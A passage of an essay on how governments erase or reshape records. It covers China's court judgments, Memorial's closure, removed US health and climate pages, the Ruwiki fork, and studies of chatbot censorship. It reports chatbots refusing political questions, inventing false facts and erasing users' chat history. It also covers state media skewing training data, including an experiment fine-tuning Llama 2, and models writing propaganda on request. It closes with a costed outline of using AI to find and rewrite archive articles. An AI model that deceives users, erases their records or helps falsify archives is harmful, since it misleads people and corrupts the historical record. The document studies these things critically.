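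Liebman and colleagues could study the removals because they had their own copy of 42 million judgments that the site had published by September 2018. They found that officials had removed hundreds of thousands of criminal cases, some because they embarrassed the courts or the police, some because they revealed social problems, and others because they might inspire copycat crimes. Officials often removed every case on a charge because a few were sensitive, which the researchers call "sensitivity contagion". If ten of 5,000 judgments are embarrassing, deleting all 5,000 hides which ten they were but leaves a much more obvious gap.

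A copy of the site can't reveal judgments that courts never posted. To estimate those, the same research group used case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order every year, so the published numbers contain information about the missing ones. Statisticians used the same idea in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If a division has published *k* judgments and the highest case number among them is *m*, the estimated total is

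*m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1

If a division has published nine judgments and the highest case number among them is 90, the estimate is 90 × (1 + 1/9) − 1 = 99 cases, which would mean the court has published about 9% of them. The formula assumes that the published cases are spread randomly through the year. If a court held back everything after September, the estimate would be too low.

Wu and Yang (2026), in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, report that where researchers could check the estimates against true totals, the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. Between 2013 and 2018, courts published about 68% of their criminal cases, 57% of their administrative cases (in which citizens often sue the government) and 40% of their civil cases. Privacy partly explains the lower share for civil cases, many of which concern divorce and custody.

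By January 2026, courts in several regions were routinely hiding case numbers and replacing judges' names with "XXX". Hiding the case numbers also prevents this kind of estimate, whatever the motive. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reported that the Supreme People's Court ordered local courts to stop after complaints inside China. Domestic criticism can therefore still have some effect in China, at least when it concerns how courts publish judgments and not which cases they withhold.

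According to Caixin, the number of judgments Chinese courts posted publicly each year fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5.1 million in 2023. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* describes a document leaked in December 2023, which showed that the Supreme People's Court had told all courts to upload their judgments to a database that only court staff could read. Many lawyers feared that this database would replace the public site, but it hasn't. The public total grew from 160 million in early January 2026 to 166 million in July. At that pace the site would gain about 12 million judgments a year, well above the 2023 figure but well below that of 2020. The court system has kept the full record for itself, which suits the government because it still has to supervise its judges.

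### Shutting out readers abroad

Scholars outside China depend heavily on CNKI. On 1 April 2023 it suspended foreign downloads of dissertations, conference papers, patents and statistics. University libraries lost material they had already paid for, including some they owned permanently. Librarians in North America and Europe protested in *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) from the Council on East Asian Libraries. They also asked CNKI to stop deleting the index entries of removed items, because without an entry researchers could not learn that a dissertation existed.

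Kyoto University Library (2023) told its users that the suspension followed China's new rules on sending data abroad. Tiffert (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, suggested another possible motive, though he called it speculation. Foreign researchers had begun to analyse CNKI in bulk and had exposed censorship and military uses of seemingly harmless research. Access was restored about a year later, according to the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), but foreign libraries had learned that CNKI could end their access at any time.

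Foreign publishers have also restricted records inside China. In 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked Chinese readers from 315 articles and reviews in *The China Quarterly*, a British journal, but reversed the decision after scholars protested. Springer Nature kept more than 1,000 items blocked and described this as a condition of doing business in China. Readers elsewhere could still open the blocked items, so they could easily find out what was missing in China.

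In June 2026, *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li 2026) reported that several Chinese government websites no longer opened from many places abroad. This can happen without anything being deleted, and readers in China may not notice a change. But foreign researchers and archives can't copy pages they can't open, so they would miss any later edits.

A dead link doesn't prove censorship, because offices also break links when they redesign their websites. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) cites a finding that only about 80% of links to Chinese policy documents still worked after two years. Availability also varied by subject, differing between policies on daily life and those on national security. Messingschlager advises scholars to save dated copies and to treat disappearances themselves as evidence.

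### The closure of Memorial

Russia's government targeted Memorial, an organization that held independent copies of records. Memorial was founded in the last years of the Soviet Union and spent three decades collecting the names of Stalin's victims. It also published a database of about 40,000 members of his secret police, according to the Berlin research centre ZOiS (2026).

In December 2021, Russian courts dissolved Memorial's two main organizations for breaking the law on "foreign agents". Prosecutors also accused the group of creating a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state. Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that Russia had violated the group's right of association. Russia, which had already left the European human rights system, ignored the judgment.

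Former members continued the work in Russia and abroad, so the government widened the ban. In February 2026 it declared Memorial's successors in Switzerland and Germany "undesirable" (The Moscow Times, *Justice Ministry Designates Memorial Rights Group’s Swiss and German Successors ‘Undesirable’*, 2026). On 9 April the Supreme Court declared Memorial "extremist", so people who take part in its work can be imprisoned. In June the state's financial watchdog added Memorial and 35 supposed branches to its list of extremists. Mediazona found no obvious link between Memorial and two of the 35, including OVD-Info, which provides legal aid to political prisoners (*Russia adds Memorial and 35 “offshoots” to “extremist organisations” register*, 2026).

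Memorial's database of more than three million victims was offline by mid-April, according to *Kremlin declares Memorial an “extremist” organization* (Weiss, 2026). Weiss thought the government had shut it down. The people who ran it may also have had reason to close it, since working on it or even linking to it had become dangerous.

The names are probably safe. Memorial took many of them from printed memorial books that Russian regions published, and it distributed earlier versions of the database on disc. The 2007 discs, which the Russian government cannot take back, contain more than 2.6 million names but lack roughly half a million that Memorial added later. The ban also makes it hard to add new names, because a Russian who sends a grandfather's papers to Memorial abroad now risks prosecution.

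Russian researchers have lost access to many originals too. In 2014 a government commission kept Soviet secret-police documents from 1917 to 1991 classified for another thirty years. Moscow's Gulag museum, whose former director had asked about the destroyed prisoner cards, announced its permanent closure in February 2026. But the Soviet secret police sent copies of its orders to offices in every republic. Ukraine opened its secret-police archives to the public in 2015, so historians can read some documents in Kyiv that Russia keeps closed.

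Russia has also interfered with web archives. In June 2015 it ordered internet providers to block one page in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, because it considered the text extremist. The site encrypts its traffic, so providers could not tell which page a user was opening, and many blocked the whole archive. Encryption that protects readers can therefore force a government to choose between blocking an entire site and leaving a banned page accessible. Access to the archive returned in 2016.

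### Health and climate pages in the United States

On 29 January 2025, the US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal staff, told agencies to take down material that promoted "gender ideology". Two days later, health agencies removed pages and datasets without notice, including pages that doctors used in treating patients. The New York Times counted more than 8,000 pages missing from websites across the government within days. Some, such as guidance on contraception, had little to do with gender.

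Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued within days. On 11 February, Judge John Bates, who later ruled on presidential records, ordered three agencies to restore the pages the group had listed (Stone, 2025, *Judge orders restoration of federal health websites*). The agencies put many of the pages back with a notice at the top rejecting parts of the content.

Bates ruled for the doctors again on 2 July. He accepted that the government may say what it wants about gender, but found that it had ignored the procedures Congress requires before an agency acts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data*. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required the plaintiffs to list the pages they relied on. The government then had to restore those pages as they stood at midnight on 29 January and undo any substantial edits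 made because of the two directives.

The judge's order covered only pages that someone had noticed were missing and put on a list. By late July, the government said it had restored 67 of the 212 listed pages, and some of the rest were missing or incomplete (Danford, 2025, *Judge orders restoration of deleted federal health data*). San Francisco, which had joined the case, later announced that the government had restored access. In September, the government settled a separate suit by medical groups in Washington State and agreed to restore more than 100 pages and datasets.

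Edits attracted less attention than deletions. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet*, Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim compared US federal health datasets that agencies had changed early that year with older copies in the Wayback Machine. Agencies had substantially changed 114 of the 232 datasets, and in 106 of those they had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". They noted the change in only 15 of the 114. The numbers seemed to be the same, but the two words can mean different things in a survey, so a researcher who downloads the new file may misinterpret people's answers.

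In 2025 United States agencies removed, edited or stopped updating climate and environmental records. In February the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed EJScreen, a map that showed pollution alongside the income and race of the people living nearby. In May the national weather and ocean agency, NOAA, stopped updating its list of disasters that had each cost at least a billion dollars. At the end of June the government took down the website that hosted the National Climate Assessments, reports that Congress requires. In December the EPA removed the mention of fossil fuels from a page on the causes of climate change. Farmers and environmental groups sued the Agriculture Department for removing climate pages, and in May it agreed to restore them before a judge had ruled.

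Volunteers had prepared for some of this. A group of libraries and archives has saved federal websites at the end of every presidential term since 2008. Harvard's law library had copied more than 311,000 datasets from data.gov, the government's main data catalogue, by February 2025. Other volunteers saved health data in the days before the January removals, and a coalition of environmental researchers soon put a working copy of EJScreen online.

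These copies preserved what agencies had already published but couldn't replace the agencies' later work. A copy of EJScreen grows less useful each year unless somebody adds new pollution readings. Climate Central, a nonprofit, however, hired the scientist who had run the disaster list and resumed updating it in October 2025, which was possible because much of the underlying data was still available. Volunteers could not have done the same for a national health survey, which needs interviewers and the cooperation of thousands of households.

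American courts could order pages restored. Chinese lawyers could not expect the same from the Supreme People's Court when it had deleted the records itself, and in Russia the courts closed Memorial. American reporters found the gaps quickly, while finding them in China took a historian with old paper records. Outside copies helped in all three countries, but mostly for people who already suspected that something was missing.

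### A few archives for the whole web

Many of these comparisons relied on a single nonprofit library, the Internet Archive in San Francisco. Its programs, called crawlers, visit web pages and save dated copies. It has preserved more than a trillion pages since 1996, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Journalists use the copies to show that someone has edited a page, and courts cite them.

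A large collection held by one organization is easy to damage. In October 2024 hackers stole data on about 31 million of the Archive's user accounts, and an attack on its servers took the site offline for days. The Archive has also faced expensive lawsuits. Book publishers won a case over its lending of scanned books in 2023, and it withdrew some 500,000 titles before losing its appeal in September 2024. Record companies settled another case in 2025. A large enough judgment could have threatened the Archive's saved web pages too, although neither case concerned them.

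The newest problem is that news publishers are restricting the Archive's crawlers, fearing that AI companies will use the Archive to get articles for training without paying. The New York Times told Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, that it was blocking the crawlers because the Wayback Machine gives AI companies unauthorized access to its work, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Next Web counted at least 241 news organizations in nine countries that had restricted the crawlers. By May 2026 Nieman Lab had found more than 340 local news outlets limiting the Archive's access, according to the Internet Archive's *FAQ* (2026). The two counts may overlap.

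The restrictions vary in strength. A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, which they may ignore, or set its servers to block them. Either measure can leave the Archive with its old copies but no new ones. The Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). This does less harm because the Archive still has the copies and could show them later.

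The publishers' complaint is reasonable, since an archive that anyone can read is also easy for a company to copy. The Internet Archive has limited bulk downloads and works with Cloudflare, an internet security company, to watch for bots. Blocking the archive does little to stop companies from scraping publishers' own websites, and does more to stop readers from checking whether a newspaper has quietly changed a story. It also hurts other journalists, such as B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news and depends on saved articles from papers that have closed, according to *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

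Publishers could instead let archives copy everything, provided the archives keep recent articles closed for some years. The British Library already does something similar. The law lets it collect British websites without permission, and readers can see most of the copies only inside certain libraries. That protects publishers, but readers still depend on a few institutions. A cyberattack in October 2023 made the library's web archive unavailable for more than a year.

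## State-controlled encyclopedias and chatbots

Most people who want to know about a massacre or a court case read an encyclopedia article or ask a chatbot rather than visit an archive or compare saved copies of a web page. A government that controls these summaries can influence what most people learn without destroying or altering the original records. A student who reads that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was "supposedly" poisoned has little reason to look for the laboratory findings, even if they are online.

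Wikipedia is the most important of these summaries for history. In a survey by Burkholder and Schaffer (2021), it ranked sixth among people's sources of information about the past, ahead of museum visits, college courses and social media.

The publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* tried to control copies that people already owned by sending subscribers pages to replace the article on Beria. In 2019 President Vladimir Putin proposed replacing Wikipedia with its successor, the *Great Russian Encyclopedia*. According to Meduza's *The death of the 'Wikipedia killer'*, the new encyclopedia had no biography of Putin or Navalny and nothing about the invasion of Ukraine. It closed in 2024 after the government stopped paying for it. That year Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to Putin, suggested a cheaper method, in which a Russian site would copy the 99% of Russian Wikipedia that he called "neutral"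 and replace the rest. Ruwiki was already doing much the same by then.

### A copy of Wikipedia with selected changes

Vladimir Medeyko had run Wikimedia RU, the association of Wikipedia's supporters in Russia. In May 2023 he announced Ruwiki, which would start with copies of Russian Wikipedia's 1.9 million articles. One Wikipedia contributor told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) that Ruwiki would censor itself to comply with Russian law. Copying the articles was legal because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse and change its text.

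*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) identifies what Ruwiki changed. Ruwiki and Wikipedia use the same software, which numbers every saved version of an article, and Ruwiki had copied these numbers along with the text. The researchers took the number of each Ruwiki article's latest version and searched for it in Wikipedia's edit history. If they found it, Ruwiki had only copied the article. If not, Ruwiki's editors had changed it, and the researchers compared the new text with the last version the two sites had in common.

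Researchers checked 1,925,452 articles between May and September 2023. Ruwiki had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75%, and another 0.92% were unavailable. In nearly half of the changed articles, the editors had altered only elements such as formatting, references or images.

But the editors concentrated on popular subjects. The changed articles received 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Those with changes to the text made up 0.96% of all articles and received about 9.6% of the views, ten times the average per article. These are views of the originals on Wikipedia, so they don't show how many people read the altered versions.

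| What the edits did | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Moved occupied places from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
| Updated templates, references and geographical labels | 18.2% |
| Added labels for places, culture and age limits | 11.8% |
| Replaced terms such as "war" and "invasion" | 11.2% |
| Removed notices telling editors to be careful | 10.4% |
| Cut or softened mentions of sanctions | 8.2% |
| Added Russian legal labels to articles on medicines | 5.3% |
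| Changed articles on LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

About 44% of Ruwiki's edits concerned the war in Ukraine, and much of the rest was routine maintenance. Ruwiki had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine. Its editors often removed references to Ukrainian government websites and added official Russian ones, so readers who follow the footnotes are more likely to reach a Russian government source.

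The percentages in the table are approximate. An OpenAI language model summarized each edit in up to 40 words, a program grouped the summaries, and the same model named the groups and checked whether each edit belonged in its group. It classified 78% as belonging at first and 92% after reassigning the others, but the same model made and checked those reassignments. A simpler count supports the main result. Ruwiki's editors added the name "Donetsk People's Republic", Russia's term for an occupied region, to 1,598 articles.

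The study covers only Ruwiki's first months and leaves out articles that Ruwiki wrote from scratch. Some later changes went further. In June 2025 Meduza's *A useless add-on* reported that Ruwiki's article on the war began by calling it "an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the U.S. and NATO". The article on Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, noted that his term had ended without a new election but did not explain that Ukrainian law bars elections under martial law.

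Copying Wikipedia and changing a few articles is much cheaper than writing a new encyclopedia, and probably more persuasive. Someone who looks up chemistry or ancient Egypt on Ruwiki finds a normal Wikipedia article, which may make them trust its articles about Ukraine. But the copying made the changes easy to detect, because the originals remained on Wikipedia.

### Few readers, and a threat to Wikipedia

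Ruwiki's backers spent an estimated 2 billion rubles (about $22 million) on the site, according to *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors*, an opinion piece by Victoria in Wikipedia's community newspaper. They bought billboards and decorated a Moscow metro train. In June 2025 the government's online services portal advertised the site in a mass email.

Few people seem to have responded. In one month in 2025, people searched for "Ruwiki" 35,336 times on Yandex, Russia's main search engine, and for "Wikipedia" 5,523,689 times, or 156 times as often. Victoria is hardly neutral, but the numbers are Yandex's. They may understate Ruwiki's audience, because people can reach an article without searching for the site by name. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in November 2026 that Ruwiki's most popular article of the year, on Cleopatra, had almost 1.5 million views. By comparison,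 Russian Wikipedia gets a billion views worldwide in some months and has about 45 million monthly users in Russia, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”*

Russia had not blocked Wikipedia as of 1 December 2026, but the pressure on it has grown since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That July, the government ordered search engines to warn users that Wikipedia spread false information about the war, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Search Engines to Label Wikipedia as ‘War Fakes’ Spreader* (2022) reported. Courts fined the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that owns Wikipedia, for refusing to delete articles. In December 2023 the members of the association Wikimedia RU agreed to dissolve it, and in 2024 the government labelled it a "foreign agent".

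On 28 August 2026, much of Russia lost access to Wikipedia overnight, but access returned later that day, according to The Moscow Times' *Access Restored to Wikipedia in Russia After Overnight Outage* (2026). On 19 November, prosecutors warned the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that they might declare it "undesirable" for a "targeted information campaign to destabilise the situation" in Russia (Mediazona, *Citation incoming*, 2026). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) reports that they gave no evidence. The label would let the government block the site and prosecute Russians who edit Wikipedia, donate to it or share links to it.

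Kolomychenko argues that the government has held back from blocking Wikipedia because a block would stop people in Russia, including government employees, from editing it. They could still read the site through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location and gets around blocks, but Wikipedia doesn't let people edit through one. Early in the war, Wikipedia users caught government employees changing articles from official internet addresses.

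The government gave a different reason in 2023, saying Russia needed a full equivalent before closing off Wikipedia, according to Vesti.az. If that was sincere, Ruwiki can be useful to the government even with few readers, because officials can point to it as a replacement when they block Wikipedia.

In January 2026 Andrei Svintsov, a senior member of parliament, said the government might consider restricting Wikipedia within a year or two, which could mean blocking individual pages on Russian history (Aliyeva (2026), in *Russia may partially restrict access to Wikipedia*). Blocking individual pages would be hard because Wikipedia encrypts its traffic, so Russia would have to block the whole site or none of it, as with the Wayback Machine in 2015.

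Even a complete block of Wikipedia in Russia would not destroy any articles. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes full copies that anyone can download, and many people outside Russia have them. The block would mainly affect people who look something up casually and won't turn on a VPN to do it.

### Rules for chatbots

People can ask a chatbot instead of reading an encyclopedia article. A chatbot runs on a *large language model*, an AI system that learns to produce and analyse text from a very large amount of writing, called its *training data*. A government can influence the chatbot's answers by regulating the company that makes it, or by filling the internet with text that the model will learn from.

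China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before a company launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. It must also use lawful training data, and screen and retrain the model to prevent illegal answers.

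In 2024, 238 services completed the registration. The regulator also checks services after they register. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI. It reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

Russian chatbot companies are subject to general speech laws, such as the March 2022 law that punishes "false information" about the army. In 2024 Meduza found that a chatbot made by Yandex avoided awkward questions by asking users to change the subject. That October, Ruwiki added a search assistant that uses Yandex's model and bases its answers on Ruwiki's articles. When Meduza tried it in June 2025, it even discussed what people might criticize Putin for, though only vaguely. A chatbot that draws on censored articles apparently needs to refuse fewer questions. But Ruwiki's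 editors had not managed to revise everything, and the assistant still recommended VPNs and explained how to get around Russia's website blocks, with a reminder that this might be illegal.

### What Chinese models refused to answer

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the fullest comparison of Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, taking the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, from events censored on social media, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations.

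| Model | Refused to answer in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The Chinese models differed from the American ones mainly in how often they refused to answer. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely wrong answers about as often as the GPT models did, while DeepSeek did so at least twice as often.

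Users can infer from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, but a wrong answer may give them no such sign. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, it replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the system that blocks foreign websites and praised the government for creating a "clean space". The people most likely to ask about Liu are those who don't know who he was, and they are less likely to notice the error about him.

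Chatbots can also destroy records of what users ask. After certain prompts, Ernie Bot told users to change the topic and erased the earlier conversation from their history.

Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than regulation for why Chinese models refused more often than American ones. If training on already censored text alone explained the gap, Chinese models should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models refused more because they were technically weaker or aimed at different customers, the gap should also have appeared on less sensitive topics, but it was much smaller on the 30 such topics tested.

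The tested version of ChatGLM came out before China's rules took effect, and it refused least often of the four models. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals. But ChatGLM also came from a university, and a comparison with only one early model can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of its other differences.

The study doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals, because Pan and Xu compared models that different companies had built in different ways and never saw the same model with and without regulation. To prove it, a researcher would need something like versions of one company's model from before and after the company had to comply. But the regulator's own reports show that it presses companies to block political content. Together with Pan and Xu's comparisons, these reports make regulation the most likely main cause.

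### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots made by foreign companies that it cannot regulate, through websites that the companies copy for training data. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts found that AI systems trained on Wikipedia associated political concepts with quite different adjectives than systems trained on a censored online encyclopedia. Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to use its articles to train language models.

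*State media control influences large language models* (2026), a later paper by Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues, traced the influence of state media in six studies.

The first study looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training AI. The researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched about 189 million Chinese-language pages for long stretches of the same wording and found matches in 3.1 million, or 1.64%. That is 41 times the number of pages CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches was as high as 24%.

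Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news websites, so an AI company that removed every official Chinese site from its training data would still have most of the propaganda.

Companies do not usually publish their training data, so the second study tested commercial models for signs that they had seen the same text. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages.

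In the third study, an experiment, researchers trained copies of Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta that anyone can download and retrain, on different sets of Chinese documents. A copy trained on only 6,400 government-scripted articles gave answers about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves seem to matter, not just the topics.

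When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original Llama 2 answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy, while a version trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered yes.

This experiment is the paper's best evidence that state media can change a model's answers, because the researchers controlled what each copy of the model was trained on. But Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese, so a few thousand articles probably affected it more than they would a model already trained on billions of Chinese sentences. The 80% also measures only how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

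If commercial models had learned from state media, they should give answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time. When an AI model did the judging, the effect was stronger in larger models, rising from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o.

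A difference between a model's answers in Chinese and English does not show which is closer to the truth, since English-language writing about China has its own biases. It also does not show that the state caused all of the difference. Censorship removes criticism that would otherwise be in the training data, but Chinese people may also write more warmly about their country for other reasons.

The fifth study repeated the test with real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar, so the effect isn't limited to questions that researchers wrote.

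The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway. It again compared answers in the local language with answers in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. Still, the pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish.

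Waight and colleagues expect state media to influence chatbots most when they publish a lot, repeat the same phrases, and write in a language that is mostly limited to one country and has little other text online. If so, a small dictatorship with its own language might influence chatbots in that language more than China does in Chinese. State media also tend to be free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers or block the programs that collect training data, so propaganda makes up a larger share of the text available to AI companies.

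Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been an accidental side effect of propaganda written for human readers, but that governments may now start writing for the models.

### Neutral questions and requests for propaganda

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeat a government's false version of a historical event, which none of these other studies did. Its test, HistoricalMisinfo, contains 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a false or misleading one that a government or political movement has promoted. For every event, the researchers wrote prompts for 11 situations, such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label or a social media post. Three other AI models then judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

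| Model | Not factual, neutral prompt | Not factual, false version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Under neutral prompts, the models rarely presented the false version as the truth. The judges gave that rating to 0.8% to 4.2% of the non-factual answers, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1-mini, that was about one in a thousand of all its answers. More often, the models treated the true and false versions as equally credible, or they softened or left out the worst facts, for example by describing a famine that a government had caused as "agricultural difficulties". The models did worse on social media posts and museum labels than on fact checks and textbook chapters.

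Some of the errors had nothing to do with propaganda. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and the Soviet government covered it up. When the researchers asked one model for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident that year, it described a dam failure that never happened. The model lacked the correct information, and its answer matches no government's story. Such answers still count as non-factual, so the rates in the table overstate how much propaganda the models repeat.

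In the second column of results, the prompts instead told the model to argue for the false version, for example by writing a post that defends a country against "false accusations". Someone who asks for this knows what they are getting, and may want it for a debate class or a novel. They are not misled as a student with an honest question can be. The danger is to people who later read the text without knowing how it was produced. The high rates therefore show that these models often write propaganda when asked, but not that they give most users false history.

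No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, and 84% of the events come from seven countries. The AI judges did reasonably well in a small check, agreeing with the majority of five human raters on 86% of 30 answers.

### Whether newer models do better

Nearly all the models in these studies are small or several generations old, and such results date quickly, as an older audit shows. In September 2023, for *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova asked ChatGPT and early chatbots from Google and Microsoft about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. At best, about half of the answers were accurate. Google's chatbot was almost twice as likely to be wrong in Russian as in English or Ukrainian. Two of the three products have since been renamed, and current models can answer far more questions about history correctly.

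Better knowledge will not necessarily remove a political slant, however. In Waight and colleagues' tests, the larger models' answers in Chinese favoured the Chinese government more strongly than the smaller models' did. The team reports replicating three of its studies, including the 37-country comparison, with the newest models available when the paper came out in 2026. Readers can explore the results on the team's companion site.

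AI companies could remove the differences between a chatbot's answers in different languages, for instance by having the model translate every question into English before it answers. State media would still be in the training data, but outsiders could no longer detect their influence by comparing answers across languages.

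## What AI changes: fabricating and rewriting records at scale

State media can influence a chatbot's answers without anyone changing the original records. A government could also use AI to change the records themselves. Soviet censors never had enough people to do this by hand at scale, but a language model can do most of the reading and rewriting.

Suppose a government wants to remove a disgraced minister from the digital archive of a national newspaper. It has four jobs to do, and AI makes all of them cheaper:

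1. **Finding every mention.** A keyword search finds the minister's name but misses an article that calls him "the member for the northern district", or a photograph with no caption. A model that goes through every page can catch many of these.
2. **Rewriting each article.** The new version needs the vocabulary of its time and roughly the old length, or it won't fit the page.
3. **Keeping linked records consistent.** If someone else now opened the bridge in 1987, the index, the photo caption and the tenth-anniversary article all have to agree.
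4. **Producing support.** The man who now opened the bridge needs letters about it, a photograph of the ceremony and perhaps an entry in the budget.

Hobbyists already make convincing supporting material for invented history. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* describes pictures of a great earthquake in 2001 that never happened. *The Rise of Artificial History* (Forman and Neikrie, 2024) describes a YouTube channel with news broadcasts from a world in which Nazi Germany won the war, some in the voice of the American newsreader Walter Cronkite. The channel is a fan page for a video game, so it wasn't trying to fool anyone.

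Sheer quantity can make a forgery more believable. According to Index on Censorship, the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper accepted the forged Hitler diaries as genuine partly because there were so many of them. The forger had written some sixty volumes by hand, an amount of text that a language model could produce in an afternoon.

### The cost of rewriting ten million articles

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose the newspaper archive has 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, and 1% of them mention the minister. Assume a price of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, close to what companies charged for small models in 2025. Assume also that a person takes three minutes to read an article and half an hour to rewrite one, and works 2,000 hours a year.

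| Job | Cost with AI | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 10 million articles | $5,000 | 250 years |
| Rewrite the 100,000 that mention him | $250 | 25 years |
| Read everything again to check for contradictions | $5,000 | 250 years |
| Total | $10,250 | 525 years |

Even at ten times the estimated price, the job would cost about $100,000, which any government could afford. The estimate leaves out the engineers' salaries and the human checks that a careful forger would want. Altering photographs would cost more than altering text, but the saving is similar. At four hours per print, a retoucher can alter 500 a year, so 10,000 prints would take him twenty years.

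AI makes it almost free to alter the copy of a record on a government's own server, but it does little to help the government find copies that other people hold. Soviet officials once planned to check 400,000 libraries. At one library a day, 250 days a year, a single inspector would have needed 1,600 years. AI would not shorten that much, because someone would still have to go to each library and check the shelves.

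### Two experts and twenty Victorian passages

Rewritten articles are useful only if readers believe them. Modern language models can imitate old prose, but they are also trained on later writing, so a modern idea or phrase may slip in. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) avoided this in *TIMECAPSULE* by training a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. The 136,302 documents were mostly British and included novels, periodicals and parliamentary papers. Training took 118 hours on a rented AI chip, which would cost about $350 at an assumed $3 an hour.

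They then showed 20 paragraphs to two English professors who study writing and nineteenth-century literature. The model had written half of them, and the rest came from authors such as Dickens and Trollope or from official reports. One professor identified all ten generated passages. The other mistook four of them for genuine, including one about life in a country parish that he thought was probably authentic because it was so boring.

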